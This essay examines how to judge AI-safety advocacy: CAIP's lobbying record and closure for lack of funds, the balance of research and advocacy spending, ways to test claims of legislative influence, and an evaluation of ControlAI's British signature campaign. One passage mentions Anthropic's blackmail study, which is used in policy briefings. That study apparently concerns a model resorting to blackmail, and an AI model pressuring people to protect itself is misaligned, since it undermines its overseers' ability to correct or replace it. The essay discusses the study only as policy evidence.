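CAIP held about 135 meetings for each office that accepted edits (406 meetings and three offices). This ratio is a poor measure of efficiency. CAIP tried to meet most of the aides responsible for AI about once a quarter, so many of the meetings were introductions or repeat visits to offices that had no bill to edit. The ratio also counts every edit equally, so a group could easily improve it by meeting only friendly offices and asking them for trivial changes.

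Green-Lowe's main defense was that the relationships would become useful later, when a disaster or public pressure made Congress want to act. This is plausible, but a group could use the same argument to defend almost any record. A group that relies on it should say in advance what signs of progress it expects before then, such as committee lawyers asking for its advice. Green-Lowe reported that committee lawyers were already doing this.

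The 15 proposals that CAIP submitted for the 2026 defense and spending bills would have made a better test. Several offices had invited CAIP to submit them. Each asked for something specific, so anyone with a copy could have counted the successes by checking the final laws. CAIP closed before Congress finished those bills.

### How the Center for AI Policy closed

CAIP raised money easily in 2024, when several donors gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. It grew to ten staff by January 2025 and needed at least $1.6 million a year. Its funding then fell by more than half. Green-Lowe listed eight funders that CAIP had approached without success, including Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund. In May CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month. It had shut down for lack of funding by early June, according to Transformer's *The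 moratorium fight continues*.

Green-Lowe said that none of the funders had offered a specific criticism. The former staff member, however, criticized CAIP for hiring too quickly, putting people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacking technical expertise. Staff disagreed about its direction, and two members of the founding team left early. The former staff member also thought that funders set too high a standard for advocacy groups, and wrote of CAIP's impact that "we don't really know".

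That is a more believable assessment than Green-Lowe's, which was part of an appeal for donations. Outsiders still can't tell how much each problem contributed, because funders rarely publish their reasons for rejecting a group. Congress had not yet decided on the 15 proposals when CAIP closed, so the closure doesn't show that its lobbying had failed. But it shows the danger of building relationships over several years with money that may run out in a few months. A group that plans to influence an annual bill should have enough money to last until Congress passes it.

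### Whether to fund advocacy or research

Green-Lowe believes the AI safety movement spends too much on research and too little on advocacy. In 2025 he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He argues that good policy ideas do not spread automatically, and that researchers are producing more of them than advocates can bring to Congress.

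The former staff member made a similar argument about money, estimating with 90% confidence that direct advocacy receives between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding. Someone familiar with the funders gave a best guess of 2.5%, or about $20 million of the $800 million that the former staff member thought the field spent each year. These figures are rough because funders don't publish all their grants.

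Segerie restated the case in July 2026. Governments and companies still do not apply safety measures that researchers have recommended for years, such as mandatory screening of DNA orders, so Segerie thinks a lack of political will is now the main obstacle. Segerie would like at least one advocate for every researcher, and perhaps three, but acknowledges a stake in the question because CeSIA does advocacy.

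One reader doubted that the existing measures would be enough, and another warned that today's tests might not work on models that keep learning after release. Segerie replied that people would find out by applying the measures. A professional policy advocate agreed with most of the essay but defended research on audiences, because some messages put people off and others divide them by party.

The main argument for caution is that bad advocacy can turn an issue into a partisan fight or put a flawed rule into law, while bad research usually only wastes time. The former staff member accepts that this justifies a higher standard for advocacy groups, but not one as high as funders now set. Segerie answers, correctly, that AI policy is already partisan and the current rules are already flawed, but the partisanship and the rules could still get worse.

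The number of researchers per advocate doesn't show where the next person would be most useful. One good experiment can support hundreds of meetings, and Segerie uses Anthropic's blackmail study in every presentation to policymakers. But a fifth report recommending the same audits may not change anyone's mind. The 2025 figures are also out of date. Public First's spending on Alex Bores's primary alone equaled about three quarters of the former staff member's estimate for a year of advocacy. But campaign ads can't replace people who can explain a clause to an aide, and there may still be a shortage of those people.

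A funder can choose between research and advocacy on a particular clause by asking what is missing. If nobody knows how many trivial events the 72-hour rule would cover, the funder should pay a researcher to test the definition. If someone has tested it but no committee aide has seen the results, the funder should pay an advocate to show them to one.

### How to test a claim of influence

Suppose the hospital security chief in Ogden believes that she got the words "during testing or use" into the Commerce Committee chair's bill. She can test this in four ways:

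1. **Compare the drafts.** If the words were already in the version from before she wrote, she didn't put them there. Unusual wording that matches hers is better evidence than a general idea that many people share.
2. **Date the contact.** She needs the date of her email and the date of the change. An aide may also have finished the new text some time before releasing it.
3. **Ask the recipient.** "Where did this wording come from?" is a better question than "Did our memo help?", because a polite aide will say yes to the second.
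4. **Look for rival causes.** Another group may have asked for the same words, a company may have dropped its objection, or a new incident may have made the gap obvious.

The easiest way to keep this evidence is a log. An invented entry might read:

> January 12: We sent the aide our wording. The January 8 draft covered only released products. January 20: The new draft covers testing. The aide says two other groups asked for this and that the senator raised it after reading about the Hugging Face attack. We probably made the change somewhat more likely.

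The log should include every request, even those the office ignored, since any group looks persuasive if it records only its successes. It should also include an estimate of how likely the change would have been without the group. If three groups each claim full credit for the same clause, a funder may count that clause three times.

One of CAIP's claims shows how these tests work. CAIP endorsed Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, for Congress. Kean later wrote to the heads of AI companies about their voluntary security commitments, and Green-Lowe said the letter echoed language from CAIP's survey of candidates. The timing is consistent with the claim, but the commitments were public and other people were asking about them too. The claim would be stronger if the letter used a distinctive phrase found elsewhere only in the survey, or if Kean's staff confirmed it.

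CAIP's claim about the three offices is harder to check because Green-Lowe followed Washington custom and would not name them. In such cases, a group could ask the aides for permission to show the drafts to one independent evaluator, who would then phone the aides in confidence.

Official documents can provide public evidence of a group's influence. In *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), Segerie uses citations of CeSIA's recommendations in official documents as one of the main measures of CeSIA's success. But Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objects that officials tend to cite language they already found acceptable. A high count could therefore mean that CeSIA asks for things officials can easily accept. Recording which requests officials first rejected and later adopted would help.

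Private work is the hardest to credit with results. Segerie says that 70% of CeSIA's work is memos and letters to individual policymakers, and thinks funders may overlook such work because they can't see it. A colleague of Segerie's pointed out that public pressure may have made it possible for private advisers to succeed. Groups that work in private therefore have the most to gain from keeping a good log of their work.

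### An evaluation of ControlAI's campaign in Britain

A 2026 evaluation of ControlAI's work with British lawmakers tried to measure the results against those of other campaigns. lgonza and a coauthor chose eight UK campaigns and recorded how many politicians or voters each had signed up, how long it took, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and includes some of its staff. They disclosed this, let ControlAI comment on a draft and asked readers for criticism.

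By May 2026, after 16 months and more than 160 meetings, ControlAI had 125 signatures on its statement about the dangers of superintelligence. The table compares ControlAI's campaign with three of the campaigns. The last two columns are calculated from the evaluation's figures.

| Campaign | Signatures | Time | Staff working on Parliament | Signatures per month | Signatures per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
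| ControlAI, on superintelligence | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 4 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 7 | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 10 | 6–12 |

ControlAI did well, especially since few politicians had heard of superintelligence when it began. But the evaluation's conclusion that no comparable campaign had fewer resources is too strong. Zero Hour had fewer staff working on Parliament and may have gathered more signatures per staff-year, although it had about 75,000 registered supporters. The Big Ask was faster, but it needed many more staff and asked lawmakers only to add their names to a parliamentary motion.

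A bigger problem is that all eight campaigns were well known and fairly successful, so the comparison cannot show how often a campaign collects signatures quickly and then achieves nothing. The evaluators also rated ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment, though its statement asks the government to keep a promise it had already made. Ratings from independent raters who didn't know which campaign was which would have been more convincing.

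ControlAI reports that about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support it signed after a meeting. The meetings may not have persuaded all of them, because politicians who agree to meet may be more sympathetic than those who refuse. At that rate, 160 meetings would account for only about 78 of the 125 signatures. The rate excludes politicians who signed by email or before their meeting began.

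Critics have also questioned the value of the signatures. A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* complained that the signatures were the post's only evidence of ControlAI's effectiveness. The commenter counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signers at the time. Segerie argues that ordinary legislators who sign a statement can rarely act on it, and that people with power generally can't sign.

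Figures in the evaluation support Segerie's point. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, British ministers had at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The evaluators warn that this is not a fair comparison, because ControlAI concentrated on lawmakers outside the government. But ministers usually decide what goes into a government bill.

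The amendment that eleven members of the Commons sponsored in March 2026 is better evidence of influence than the signatures. Alex Sobel, a Labour member who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. An evaluator could compare ControlAI's suggestions with Sobel's text and ask him what he would have written without them. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment when the evaluation came out.

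The Big Ask got further. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began, and the bill became law in 2008. But signatures were only part of the effort. About 200,000 people wrote to their representatives, and more than 100 organizations joined the coalition.

ControlAI could also test its briefings by randomly choosing which lawmakers to invite first, then comparing their questions, amendments and votes on AI with those of lawmakers not yet invited. It should keep lawmakers who refused to meet in the invited group when making this comparison.
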